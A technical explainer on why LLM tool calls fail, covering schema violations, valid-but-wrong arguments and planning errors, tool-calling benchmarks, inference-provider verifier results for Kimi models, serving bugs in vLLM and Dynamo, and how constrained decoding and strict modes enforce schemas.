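# Reliability barriers to LLM tool use: schema violations, argument errors and planning failures

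## How a model calls a tool and where a call can fail

Tool calling, or function calling, lets a large language model operate other software. On its own, a language model only produces text, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, so it cannot look up an order or move money. With tool calling, the model writes a short structured request that names a function and gives its arguments, and other software reads the request and runs the function. The function usually calls an API (application programming interface), the set of requests that a piece of software accepts from other programs.

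The software around the model, which developers call the harness, supplies the tools, runs the calls and returns the results. *How tool use works*, Anthropic's guide for its Claude models, states, "The model never runs anything on its own." This arrangement creates the reliability problem because the model writes a new call each time, from a description in its prompt, and the software that receives the call expects an exact form. A programmer, by contrast, writes an ordinary API call once and tests it.

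### The loop

Suppose an online shop runs a support agent with two tools. The first, `get_order`, takes an order number and returns the items, their prices and the currency. The second, `create_refund`, sends money back to the customer. A customer writes that the kettle in order A1042 arrived broken and asks for a refund. The kettle cost 49.90 euros. The order also contained some mugs and came to 84.40 euros in all. The agent should call `get_order`, read the kettle's price, and then call `create_refund` for that sum. It goes like this:

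1. The harness sends the model the customer's message together with the tool definitions, each of which holds a tool's name, its description and a schema for its arguments.
2. The model writes either a reply to the customer or a tool call.
3. Software parses the call and checks it against the schema.
4. The tool runs.
5. The harness adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back to the model, which writes the next call or the final reply.

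The definitions in step 1 reach the model as text. OpenAI's *Function calling*, the company's developer guide, explains that its API injects them into the system message, in a syntax the model met in training, and bills them as input tokens. Anthropic's *Define tools* describes a similar system prompt that the API builds from the definitions. The model never sees the code behind `create_refund`. It has only the description, the schema and whatever results come back, and a description in a prompt does not compel anything. OpenAI calls adherence to the schema "best effort" unless the developer turns on its strict mode. (The general technique for forcing a fit is constrained decoding, which blocks every token that would break the schema.)

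The arguments normally arrive as JSON (JavaScript Object Notation), a text format that represents data as names and values inside braces. JSON Schema is a language for specifying which fields the data has, the type of each, and which ones the caller must supply. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way to connect models to tools. An MCP server answers a `tools/list` request with its tool definitions and runs a tool on a `tools/call` request, so one harness can use tools from many makers.

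Step 5 matters as much for failures as for successes, because the model can correct an error only if it receives a report of it. *Tools* (2026), the part of the Model Context Protocol specification that covers this exchange, separates two kinds of error. Protocol errors cover unknown tools and malformed requests, and a harness may pass them to the model. Tool execution errors cover failures inside the API, invalid inputs such as a date in the wrong format, and broken business rules. A harness should pass these on, since the model has a better chance of fixing them.

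### One correct call and six broken ones

Here is a definition of the refund tool, in the form that MCP uses:

```json
{
  "name": "create_refund",
  "description": "Refund a customer. Call get_order first.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "order_id": { "type": "string" },
      "amount": { "type": "number", "exclusiveMinimum": 0 },
      "currency": { "type": "string", "enum": ["EUR", "USD", "GBP"] },
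      "reason": { "type": "string" }
    },
    "required": ["order_id", "amount", "currency"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

The `required` line makes three arguments compulsory and leaves `reason` optional. The `enum` line limits the currency to three values. The last line of the schema forbids unlisted arguments; without it, a misspelt optional argument would pass the check. The instruction to call `get_order` first is in the description, which only the model reads, so no validator enforces it.

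A correct call, after the lookup, looks like this:

```json
{
  "name": "create_refund",
  "arguments": {
    "order_id": "A1042",
    "amount": 49.90,
    "currency": "EUR",
    "reason": "Kettle arrived broken"
  }
}
```

And these are six ways to get it wrong:

| Fault | What the model writes | What stops the call |
|---|---|---|
| Unparseable | `{"order_id": "A1042", "amount": 49.90, "currency": "EUR"` | The JSON parser: the closing brace is missing |
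| Missing required argument | `{"order_id": "A1042", "amount": 49.90}` | The schema check: no currency |
| Wrong type | `{"order_id": "A1042", "amount": "49.90", "currency": "EUR"}` | The schema check: the amount is a string, not a number |
| Invented tool | A call to `refund_order`, with correct arguments | The name lookup: the shop has no such tool |
| Valid but wrong amount | `{"order_id": "A1042", "amount": 84.40, "currency": "EUR"}` | Neither parser nor schema |
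| Refund before lookup | The correct call, before any call to `get_order` | Neither parser nor schema |

The refund call made before the lookup can be identical to the correct call, for instance if the customer mentioned the price. Its only error is that the agent makes it too early, before checking that the order exists, that it contained a kettle, and that nobody has already refunded it.

### Three classes of error

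A bit of notation helps to sort these. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents*, a survey, write the execution of one call as

Exec(*d*, *u*; *s*) → (*f*, *s*′)

where *d* is the tool, *u* the arguments, *s* the state of the outside world before the call (here, the shop's database), *f* the feedback to the model and *s*′ the state afterwards. The full sequence of calls and results in one attempt at a task is a trajectory.

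A schema violation occurs when software cannot parse the text as a call, *d* is not on the list of tools, or *u* does not match the schema for *d*. The top four rows of the table are schema violations. An ordinary program can detect all of them without knowing what the customer wanted.

A valid but wrong call uses a real tool with acceptable arguments, but it is not the call the task needs. The refund of 84.40 euros is one example. Another is any call made when no tool fits the request or the customer has not yet given the order number. In those cases the model should abstain, which means making no call and perhaps asking the customer a question.

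In a planning error, the trajectory omits a call, repeats one, or includes one made when *s* is not ready for it. These errors arise mainly among dependent calls, whose arguments or order depend on earlier results, as the refund depends on the lookup. MCP leaves much of the tracking of these dependencies to the model. The protocol keeps no session between calls, so a server that manages a shopping basket, for example, returns an identifier that the model has to include in each later call.

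Whether a wrong call violates the schema or passes as valid depends on how much the schema specifies. Caldeira (2026), in *Improving tool-call reliability with JSON Schema 2020-12*, built a toy bank with a rule that transfers above 10,000 dollars need an approval code. In one version, the rule appeared only in the argument descriptions. A transfer of 12,500 dollars without the code passed the schema check, and the bank's ledger refused it with only the message "transfer rejected". In the other version, the schema included the rule as an if/then condition, and the validator stopped the same call and named the missing field. A stricter schema can therefore turn some silent errors into detectable ones. It can't do this for the kettle, because the correct amount is in the shop's order record, which a schema can't access.

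Developers can also supply some arguments in code instead of leaving them to the model. OpenAI advises them not to make the model fill in arguments that the application already knows. In its refund example, if the customer has already picked an order from a menu, the tool should have no `order_id` argument, and the application's code should supply the ID.

### How ToolScan's seven patterns fit

Researchers have classified these failures in many ways. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) collects more than sixty named failure categories from 27 papers. *ToolScan* (Kokane, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), a Salesforce benchmark of 150 queries, provides a widely used list of seven patterns, which map onto the three classes as follows.

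| ToolScan pattern | In the refund example | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid format | The closing brace is missing | Schema violation |
| Incorrect function name | `refund_order` | Schema violation |
| Incorrect argument name | `total` in place of `amount` | Schema violation |
| Incorrect argument type | The amount as a string | Schema violation |
| Incorrect argument value | No currency, or 84.40 for 49.90 | Schema violation for the missing currency, valid but wrong for the amount |
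| Insufficient API calls | A lookup and then no refund | Mostly planning error |
| Repeated API calls | The same lookup again and again | Planning error |

The fit is rough in places. In ToolScan, Kokane and colleagues count an omitted required argument as an incorrect value, which groups an error that any validator catches with one that no schema can catch. *CRITICTOOL* (2025), another benchmark, files the same omission under "parameter key errors", so the two benchmarks' counts of "value errors" are not comparable. ToolScan also has no pattern for choosing a real but unsuitable tool or for making calls in the wrong order. When a model chose a patent search by title where the query needed a search by title and date, ToolScan recorded the mistake as an insufficient call.

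Albayaydh and colleagues place all seven patterns under tool invocation, which they keep separate from planning. Insufficient and repeated calls fit better under planning, since neither fault is visible in a single call. *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar division, listing stopping too early and looping over the same step as control-flow failures, separate from faulty invocations.

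ToolScan, whose scores are now out of date, tested 13 models and measured the share of each model's calls that were free of each type of error (Kokane et al.). GPT-4, the best of them, completed 73% of the queries. It scored 0.84 on insufficient calls and between 0.93 and 1.00 on everything else. GPT-4o scored 0.59 on insufficient calls and at least 0.88 on the rest. The strongest models of that time mostly wrote well-formed calls but stopped before finishing the task, while weak models did poorly on every type of error, including format errors.

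### Gorilla and invented calls

In *Gorilla*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2023) made an early measurement of invented calls. They gathered 1,645 API calls for loading machine-learning models from three public collections and had language models write the right call for a plain-English request. They counted a call as a hallucination if it matched no API in their database, and as an ordinary error if it matched a real API but the wrong one.

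Without any documentation in the prompt, GPT-4 invented 36.55% of its calls for one collection, TorchHub, and 78.65% for another, TensorFlow Hub. Patil and colleagues then trained a much smaller model, also named Gorilla, on the APIs, and it invented 6.98% and 5.40%. On TorchHub, Gorilla's overall accuracy was 59.13%, against 38.70% for GPT-4. Training had removed most of the invented calls but not the real but wrong ones, which made up 33.87% of Gorilla's TorchHub calls and 24.7% of GPT-4's.

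The GPT-4 figures do not apply to a present-day agent. Those models had to produce API names from memory, while the support agent has its two tool definitions in its context.

### Three ways to grade a call

Every failure rate depends on how somebody decided that a call had failed. There are three main methods, and a benchmark may combine them.

Structural matching parses the call into an abstract syntax tree (AST), which separates the function name, argument names and values, and compares each part with a reference answer. This takes little compute because the call doesn't have to run. Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025) use the method in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* because it scales to thousands of functions. But the result can depend on how the reference is worded. If the reference gives the refund's reason as "Item damaged", a strict grader fails "Kettle arrived broken".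 A lenient grader skips optional arguments, as the Gorilla team did with one that selects trained weights, so it misses wrong values in them. Matching a single call also doesn't show whether the lookup came first.

Execution-based grading runs the call and checks the response. This catches invented tools and arguments the API rejects, without requiring the call to match a reference's wording. But the refund of 84.40 euros runs without an error, so a grader that checks only for a successful response would pass it. Live servers can also respond inconsistently, so Kokane and colleagues ran each API call several times.

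The remaining method checks the state that calls leave behind instead of their wording. According to *LoopTool* (2025), BFCL compares the state of the simulated backend with the expected state after each turn of a multi-turn conversation. This catches the wrong amount, because the database now holds a refund of 84.40. It accepts a refund issued before the lookup if the amount happens to be right. It can also pass an agent that does nothing, if the correct outcome is an unchanged database.

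Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prefix Executability*, measured how much a check on final success can miss. They replayed trajectories call by call and marked the first call that could not execute, for example because of its schema, a missing precondition or a stale reference. In one set-up, GPT-5.4 followed an unverified plan and reached final success on 94% of 200 BFCL tasks, but only 47% of its trajectories were fully executable. At least half of the successes therefore contained a call that could not run. In a task that only reads data, such a call may only cause a delay, but when an agent moves money, a later repair may not undo an early mistake. A single graded run also doesn't show whether the agent would succeed again. Pass^k measures this as the probability that all *k* attempts at a task succeed.

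Graders also make mistakes. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026), experts reviewed 496 runs from four families of tool-calling benchmarks and disagreed with the official verdict on 92 of them (18.5%). Some graders failed agents that had reached a valid result by another route, and others passed incomplete work. Scores were also inconsistent on benchmarks that use a second language model as the grader. On LiveMCPBench, for example, 23 evaluations of the same set-up gave scores from 57.9% to 76.8%. When grading is this unreliable, a gap of a few points between two models is weak evidence that one calls tools better than the other.

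## Malformed calls and the software that produces them

An ordinary program can detect a schema violation, but finding its cause is harder. Sometimes the model writes a broken call, and sometimes the software between the model and the harness loses or damages a correct one.

### Why a model can write a broken call

For each token of a call, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the serving software picks one, usually with some randomness. This procedure doesn't check the text against a grammar or a schema. Moonshot AI warns in its *K2 Vendor Verifier*, a public test of the companies that run its Kimi K2 models, that even with a careful prompt a model may omit fields, add extra ones or nest them incorrectly.

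Small risks per token add up over the length of a call. If each of *n* tokens has an independent chance ε of breaking the format, the call is well formed with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. For calls of 100 tokens, about one in ten is malformed at ε = 0.1%, and about one in a hundred at ε = 0.01%.

In practice, some tokens are riskier than others. The model almost always gets the opening brace right, but it can make a mistake at many points in free text inside a string. Suppose the agent copies a customer's words, including quotation marks, into the refund's `reason`. JSON requires a backslash before each of those marks. If the model leaves one out, the string ends early and the parser rejects the whole call. Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Generate Structured Output with Schema Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with strings full of special characters. GPT-4o succeeded on 37.14% of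 those tasks, compared with 84.47% of tasks that only required it to follow a complex schema.

Wrong names arise in a similar way. `total` is a common name for a sum of money, so it keeps some probability even when the schema in the prompt has `amount`. Models also get tool names wrong. In *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents*, a September 2026 paper, researchers merged several tools into one. The harness then rejected 66% of the calls from Qwen3-4B, a small open model, typically because the model used the name of an original tool. Some of the rejected calls were workable actions written in the wrong form. When the researchers executed the rejected calls as the actions they stood for, success rose by 38 percentage points for Qwen3-4B and by 69 for the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B.

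When a model writes prose instead of calling a tool, the error starts with the first token of its turn, which can either open a tool call or begin a sentence. Once the model has written "I'll refund the kettle now", the most likely continuation is more prose, and the customer doesn't get the promised refund.

### From messages to tokens and back

A harness sends and receives structured messages, but the model reads and writes one long sequence of tokens, so the serving software converts between the two. An inference provider is a company or server that runs a model's weights (its learned numbers) and makes the model available through an API. Many providers use open-source serving engines such as vLLM and SGLang.

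Before the model processes a request, a chat template converts the messages and tool definitions into the text format used in the model's training. The template is a short program, usually written in the Jinja language. It inserts special tokens, which are vocabulary entries that mark structure, to show where each message begins and ends and whether it comes from the user, the model or a tool.

The model marks the calls in its output with its own special tokens. In the Kimi K2 format, as documented by the open-source library EasyDeL, one token opens the section of calls and another opens each call. An identifier follows, which for the refund would be `functions.create_refund:0`, then a token that marks the start of the arguments, the arguments in JSON, and tokens that close the call and the section. MiniMax-M2 instead puts each argument inside its own pair of XML-like tags, according to MiniMax's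 *Tool Calling Guide*.

A tool-call parser searches the output for these markers and converts what it finds into the structured call that the harness expects. Formats differ between models, so whoever runs the server has to match the parser and the template to the model. vLLM's *Tool Calling* guide, for example, specifies both in the command that starts a Llama 3.1 server. With the wrong parser, a well-formed call can reach the harness as ordinary text.

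Faults occur all along this path. Fireworks AI's *The Benchmark Gap* describes a fault in the company's own service for Kimi K2.5 that put a stray "none" into the prompt and confused the model. It advises operators not to trust a published chat template blindly. MiniMax warns that some providers sort the argument names in a schema alphabetically, which can impair its models on complex nested schemas even though the schema's meaning doesn't change.

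Parsers can also fail to separate a model's reasoning from its tool calls. A March 2026 code change to vLLM fixed a Kimi parser that let tokens leak between the two. It also raised the parser's buffer from 8 to 512 kilobytes, which matters when an argument contains a whole file. Another proposed change to vLLM concerned requests that require a tool call. The engine could constrain Kimi's output to a generic JSON format that Kimi's own parser might not recognise, so constrained decoding helps only if the parser recognises the enforced format.

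### Moonshot's test of providers running the same weights

Moonshot publishes the weights of its Kimi K2 models, so any provider can serve them. After many users complained about tool calls, Moonshot sent the same 4,000 requests to each provider and compared the responses with those of its own API. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* page describes the 2,000 requests that Moonshot has released, which average about 4,300 characters and each include a conversation history and tool definitions.

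The verifier uses two measures. Trigger similarity concerns the decision to make a call. It treats the official API's decision as the reference and computes

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

where *P* is the share of the provider's calls that occur on requests where the official API also made a call, and *R* is the share of the official API's calls that the provider matched. Schema accuracy is the share of the provider's triggered calls that pass schema validation.

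A high trigger similarity means agreement with Moonshot AI's API, but the API's decisions can be wrong. They also vary between runs because of sampling. When Moonshot ran the API repeatedly, trigger similarity averaged only 76% for K2 Thinking, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and 84% for K2-0905, an earlier version. The company therefore set the pass marks at 73% and 80%.

Schema accuracy should be 100% everywhere. These are the results of 15 November 2025 for deployments that Moonshot tested with both models:

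| Deployment | K2 Thinking | K2-0905 |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI (official) | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| Fireworks | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| Infinigence | 99.89% | 100.00% |
| SiliconFlow | 98.96% | 99.77% |
| NovitaAI | 96.46% | 100.00% |
| AtlasCloud | 95.74% | 72.44% |
| SGLang | 95.52% | 73.13% |
| vLLM | 87.22% | 76.00% |
| DeepInfra | 86.91% | 100.00% |
| Together | 84.63% | 71.96% |
| Chutes | 83.05% | 96.70% |

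A provider's score on K2-0905 is a poor guide to its score on K2 Thinking. DeepInfra produced no schema violations with K2-0905 but violated the schema in 13% of its calls with K2 Thinking. AtlasCloud did much better with K2 Thinking than with K2-0905.

A provider can also score well on schema accuracy while missing calls. Every K2-0905 call from Groq passed validation, but its trigger similarity was only 69.52% because it made 1,042 calls where the official API made 1,274. Nebius made only 644 and had the lowest similarity, 50.60%. With K2 Thinking, Chutes made too many calls, 3,657 compared with the official API's 1,958.

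### How vLLM recovered the missing calls

vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* gives the history of the engine's K2-0905 figure. An engineer ran Moonshot's test on vLLM and got only 248 calls, of which 218 were valid. Moonshot's API had produced 1,286 valid calls on the same requests. The engineer traced the difference to three bugs.

The largest bug cut off the end of the prompt. A correct prompt ends with tokens that open the assistant's turn, and the template adds them if it receives a parameter named `add_generation_prompt`. Kimi's code accepted that parameter only through a catch-all for extra options. For security reasons, vLLM passes on only the parameters that a template function explicitly declares, so it dropped this one without an error. The prompt then stopped after the user's message, and the model continued the conversation as plain text. The engineer found the bug by building the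 prompt separately and sending it to a lower-level endpoint, which removed most of the failures. Moonshot fixed it by declaring the parameter.

The next bug occurred when an earlier message contained a tool call but no text. vLLM converted the empty text into a list with one empty item. Kimi's template was written for plain text, so it printed the list's programming notation into the prompt. Moonshot changed the template to handle both forms.

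The last bug was in the parser, which found a function's name by splitting the call's identifier, such as `functions.search:2`, at the full stop. The model sometimes wrote only `search:2`, which caused the parser to raise an error and discard an otherwise valid call. The model had copied the short form from conversation histories from other systems. Moonshot's API avoids this by renaming old identifiers before the model reads them.

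The template bugs corrupted the model's input, so it often failed to write a proper call. Only the parser bug discarded calls the model had already written. In the harness, all three bugs looked like poor tool calling by the model.

After the fixes, vLLM's trigger similarity rose to 83.57%, within the range of the official API. It triggered 1,325 calls, but only 1,007 were valid, a schema accuracy of 76%. (The 1,007 figure comes from the post's results table; its text gives 971.) The engineer found that the model sometimes called tools that were not in the current request, such as an image generator that appeared only in the conversation's history. Moonshot's API blocks such calls with a constrained decoding component named the Enforcer. vLLM had no equivalent at the time.

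A missing constraint probably explains much of the K2-0905 column, because it would produce a cluster of similar scores. Besides vLLM, five deployments scored between 71.9% and 73.2%: SGLang, AtlasCloud, Together, and two that Moonshot tested only with this model, Baseten and Volc. If so, the official 100% measures the model together with its Enforcer, and K2-0905 on its own violates the schema in about a quarter of its calls on this test.

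According to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), the engine now constrains tool calls during decoding for Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026. Moonshot also replaced the Jinja template with a program that builds the token sequence directly. vLLM's version of that program treats text from users and tools as ordinary content, so it cannot be interpreted as a control token.

Wrong decoding settings can cause errors even when the template and parser work. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, which introduced a wider verifier alongside Kimi K2.6, traces a significant share of reported benchmark anomalies to these settings. They include temperature, which controls how often the software picks a less likely token.

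Providers sometimes differ little. In December 2025, a similar verifier run by MiniMax measured schema accuracy between 97.8% and 99.2% across all eight deployments of its M2 model. A month later, most deployments of M2.1 scored between 93.9% and 100%, but GMICloud's scored 84.58% and failed to return a valid response to 16% of queries even with ten attempts allowed.

### Separating parser errors from model errors

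A failed response seldom shows where the error occurred. NVIDIA's *Troubleshooting Tool Calls*, a guide to the company's Dynamo serving software, recommends requesting log probabilities, which makes the server return every generated token with its exact bytes. An engineer can join these bytes to recover the model's output before parsing, then compare it with the call the harness received.

NVIDIA applied this distinction to seven open models in June 2026. *Tool Calling Probe Snapshot for Dynamo 1.2* (2026) records failures on short test requests, for both the 1.2 release and newer development code. The figures in brackets are the failures NVIDIA attributed to Dynamo, including timeouts. The rest came from the model or the underlying engine, or needed further inspection.

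| Model | Dynamo 1.2 | Newer code |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 22 of 36 (21) | 2 of 36 (0) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 of 46 (0) | 0 of 46 (0) |
| GLM 5.1 | 4 of 48 (4) | 3 of 48 (3) |
| MiniMax 2.7 | 8 of 46 (2) | 4 of 46 (2) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2 of 48 (2) | 2 of 46 (2) |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 1 of 48 (1) | 0 of 46 (0) |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 14 of 48 (2) | 14 of 48 (2) |

Dynamo caused 32 of the 51 failures in the 1.2 release and 9 of 25 in the newer code. Kimi K2.6 accounts for most of the improvement. In the 1.2 release, its calls ended up in the reasoning text instead of the field for tool calls, which made the model look almost unable to use tools. The better serving code did not help GPT-OSS 120B, which made one call where the task needed several and answered a simple calculation in prose when the probe required a tool call.

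The probes are few, and NVIDIA counts a scenario twice if it fails in both streaming and non-streaming mode, so the percentages would not apply to real traffic. The failures do show that a parser can turn a correct call into one that is well-formed but wrong. With Gemma 4, a database query in an argument contained text that resembled one of the model's markers. The parser cut the query short, and the harness still received a well-formed call.

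### What training alone has achieved

Developers can also train the model to follow schemas more closely. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from examples of correct output. In reinforcement learning, it generates its own attempts and a program rewards the better ones. JSON suits this method because a validator can score each attempt automatically.

A pass-or-fail reward gives the model little to learn from, because a nearly perfect answer with one missing bracket earns nothing. Lu and colleagues wrote a validator that awards partial credit for the share of the output that is correct. They also had the model write short comments about the structure as it generated each field. In a brief training run with Llama-3.2 3B, a pass-or-fail reward raised the success rate on their benchmark from 28.51% to 31.15%. Adding the validator gave 35.59%, and adding the comments instead gave 44.89%.

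Full training raised the larger Llama-3.1 8B's score from 36.45% to 60.59% with fine-tuning and to 79.67%, the best result, with reinforcement learning. GPT-4o scored 61.06% without this training. The benchmark is much harder than ordinary tool use, with schemas that average about 36,000 characters and 17 levels of nesting.

The effect on actual tool calls was mixed. On live BFCL tasks, the 8B model scored 53.62% in its standard tool-calling format, 52.69% after fine-tuning and 70.10% after reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning made the model more likely to call a tool when none fitted the request. It correctly abstained in 25.49% of these cases, down from 37.26% before fine-tuning, while the model trained with reinforcement learning abstained in 65.71%. But with the 3B model, fine-tuning scored higher overall than reinforcement learning, at 64.10% compared with 57.00%.

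Other results also show large gains that stop short of a guarantee:

- Agarwal, Joshi and Rojkova (2025), in *Think Inside the JSON*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to extract data from documents, with a reward for matching both the fields and the length of the correct JSON. It filled 62.41% of fields correctly on average, against 41.43% for DeepSeek R1, a model more than 400 times its size.
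- *RL-Struct* (2025) reports structural accuracy of 25.5% without training, 58.2% after fine-tuning and 85.4% after reinforcement learning, on mathematics problems with JSON answers. On function calling, the trained model reached 91.2%.
- *DACA-GRPO* (2026) describes simple JSON benchmarks as saturated. LLaDA-8B already followed their shallow schemas 88–96% of the time, and nearly always after reinforcement learning. On harder schemas, better credit assignment during training still added up to 14.1 percentage points.

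OpenAI ran into the same limit in 2024. Training got one of its models to 93% on the company's schema tests, and adding constrained decoding raised the score to 100%.

### Malformed-call rates in 2026

Malformed calls have become uncommon for capable models on ordinary schemas. In June 2026, MiniMax measured MiniMax-M3's schema accuracy at 98.93%, or about one malformed call in 93. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (November 2026) tested four model families on BFCL v4. The Llama and Mistral checkpoints wrote every call in a valid format without help, and enforcing a schema changed their accuracy by 0.0 points.

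Malformed output can be even rarer when the format is very simple. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), a September audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, one model graded answers 486,620 times in a three-field JSON format. Its output matched the format in 100.0% of multiple-choice cases and 99.99% of open-ended ones. This shows how reliably a model can produce one small, fixed format, although these outputs were not tool calls.

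Small models are less dependable, and their scores depend more on how lenient the parser is. *Beyond Fluent Generation* (September 2026), a study of models with fewer than two billion parameters, therefore measures JSON validity in two ways. The strict measure parses the whole response. The lenient one first removes Markdown formatting and any text around the outermost braces. A correct refund call that follows the words "Here is the call:" fails the strict test but passes the lenient one.

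Comparable public figures for the flagship models released in autumn 2026 are hard to find. The detailed tests mostly cover open-weight models, because outsiders can run those on several servers and inspect the raw tokens.

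## How constrained decoding forces a call to fit its schema

Training makes a malformed call less likely but can't rule it out. Before the serving software picks each token, constrained decoding sets the probability of every token that would break the schema to zero. The model's weights don't change.

### From schema to token

Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *JSONSchemaBench*, describe the loop that engines for constrained decoding share. Together with the preparation before it, the procedure is:

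1. The engine compiles the schema into a grammar, which is a set of rules that defines every permitted string.
2. It follows the text written so far through the grammar to find the current position.
3. It works out which tokens could come next from that position and masks the others, giving them a probability of zero.
4. It renormalises the remaining probabilities, which means scaling them up so that they add up to one again.
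5. The serving software samples a token, and the engine returns to step 2.

The loop ends at the end-of-sequence token, which the mask blocks until the call is complete.

For the refund tool, a simplified grammar looks like this:

```
call    →  '{"order_id":' string ',"amount":' number ',"currency":' code reason '}'
code    →  '"EUR"'  |  '"USD"'  |  '"GBP"'
reason  →  ',"reason":' string  |  (nothing)
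```

A vertical bar separates alternatives. `string` and `number` have rules of their own, and a real grammar may also permit spaces and line breaks.

Steps 3 to 5 draw each token from a new distribution:

P_C(s_t) = P(s_t) · 1[s_t allowed] / Z_t

Here s_t is a candidate for the token at step *t*, and P(s_t) is the probability the model assigns it. The term 1[s_t allowed] equals 1 if the grammar permits the token and 0 if it doesn't. Z_t is the total probability of the permitted tokens, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

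Suppose the model has written the call as far as `"amount":` and has three candidates for the next token. The grammar requires a number, so it forbids the quotation mark, which would start a string. The other two candidates have probabilities 0.3 and 0.2, so Z_t is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5.

| Next token | Model's probability | After masking | After renormalising |
|---|---|---|---|
| `"` | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| `4` | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
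| `7` | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The mask cuts the share of calls with the wrong type from half to zero, but the odds of 4 over 7 stay at three to two. If 4 begins the correct 49.90 and 7 begins a wrong amount, the share of correct calls doubles from 30% to 60%, and the share of valid but wrong calls from 20% to 40%. Some calls that a schema check would have rejected now pass it with the wrong amount.

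The same procedure prevents the other schema violations in the refund example. The model can't leave off the closing brace, because the mask blocks the end-of-sequence token until the brace is there. It can't omit the currency, because the grammar requires it between the amount and the closing brace. If the grammar also covers tool names, the model can't write `refund_order`. The refund of 84.40 euros and the refund made before the lookup both satisfy the grammar, so the mask doesn't prevent either one.

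Grammars describe characters, but models write tokens, which may contain several characters. *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (OpenAI, 2024) gives the example of an object with a single field named `value`. The permitted first tokens include `{` and `{"`. Once the model has written `{"val`, a brace is no longer valid. The engine therefore has to check again after every token which tokens in the vocabulary are valid next.

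A mask also can't make the model finish. JSON permits white space between its elements, so a model can add spaces indefinitely without breaking a rule. OpenAI's current guide, *Structured outputs*, warns that this can happen in JSON mode, an older setting that enforces valid JSON but no particular schema. If the prompt doesn't ask for JSON, the model may write white space until it reaches the token limit.

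### Finite-state machines and context-free grammars

Engines represent the permitted strings in two main ways. One is a finite-state machine, or finite automaton, which has a fixed set of states and a list of which tokens lead from one state to another. It starts in one state and accepts a string if the tokens lead to a state marked as final. The current state is its only memory. That is enough for the refund call, where the engine only has to track which argument it has reached.

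Nested data can require more memory. Suppose the shop sells gift sets, and a refund can list single products or sets, which may contain further sets. To close the brackets correctly, the engine has to track how many are open. A machine with a fixed number of states can do this only up to a fixed depth of nesting.

A context-free grammar can handle any depth because its rules can refer to themselves:

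```
item   →  product  |  '{"items":[' items ']}'
items  →  item  |  item ',' items
```

An engine can follow a context-free grammar with a stack, adding an entry when a bracket opens and removing it when the bracket closes. OpenAI chose them for this reason. Its example is a web page whose components can contain more components of the same kind. For very simple schemas, OpenAI found that the choice makes no practical difference.

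Among open-source engines, Outlines uses regular expressions and finite automata, while XGrammar and Guidance use context-free grammars, according to *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (Dang and Ermon, 2026). *Grammar-Constrained (CFL) Reachability* (2026) describes how to convert a schema into a context-free grammar. An object with fixed fields becomes a chain of rules, each leading to at most one other. A variable-length array gets a rule that refers to itself, and a recursive reference gets a new rule.

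### OpenAI's Structured Outputs

OpenAI introduced JSON mode in 2023 and added schema enforcement, called Structured Outputs, in August 2024. The new gpt-4o-2024-08-06 scored 93% after training and 100% with constrained decoding, while the older gpt-4-0613 scored under 40% on the same tests.

Most of the improvement over the older model therefore came from the new model and its training. The mask added the last seven points, which matter because a developer must plan for a type of failure until its rate reaches zero. OpenAI also offered the constraint for function calls on its older models, including gpt-4-0613.

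OpenAI listed several exceptions at launch:

- The model could refuse an unsafe request, and the API then returned a refusal message in place of the structured output.
- The output could reach the token limit before the JSON was complete.
- The feature accepted only part of the JSON Schema language.
- When the model made several calls in parallel, they might not match their schemas.
- Values inside a valid object could still be wrong.

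Using a schema for the first time also caused a delay, because OpenAI needed up to ten seconds to process a typical schema and up to a minute for a complex one. It then reused the result.

A guarantee of valid JSON is weaker than a guarantee that the output fits a schema. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) compares the two on 100 instructions, each with its own schema. For every model tested, a general JSON grammar beat unconstrained decoding, and a grammar built from the instruction's schema beat both by a significant margin.

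### Strict modes in 2026

Several large providers now offer the constraint as a setting on each tool. In Anthropic's *Strict tool use*, adding `strict: true` to a tool definition guarantees a valid tool name and arguments that match the schema. OpenAI gives the setting the same name and recommends always turning it on.

The two companies support different parts of JSON Schema. The details here come from OpenAI's guides and from Anthropic's *Structured outputs*.

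| Feature | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Optional arguments | Developers must mark every argument as required, but can permit a null value | Yes, up to 24 across all strict schemas |
| Numeric bounds | Yes, except for fine-tuned models | No |
| Recursive schemas | Yes | No |
| Order of arguments | As in the schema | Required arguments first, then optional ones |
| Main size limits | 5,000 properties, 10 levels of nesting, 1,000 enum values | 20 strict tools, 16 arguments with union types, 180 seconds to compile |

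Neither API would accept the refund schema as it stands. For OpenAI, the shop would have to add `reason` to the required arguments and allow it to be null. For Anthropic, it would have to delete the `exclusiveMinimum` line. The grammar would then permit a refund of minus 49.90 euros, so the shop's own code would have to check the sign. Neither company lists if/then conditions as supported, so Caldeira's rule that large transfers need an approval code would have to take another form or stay in a separate validator.

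Anthropic sets its limits because larger grammars take more computation to compile. Each optional argument roughly doubles part of the grammar's state space, because the grammar has to cover calls with and without it. Union types, which let an argument be a string or null, for example, take especially large amounts of computation. Anthropic advises developers who reach the limits to reserve strict mode for tools where a schema violation would cause serious problems.

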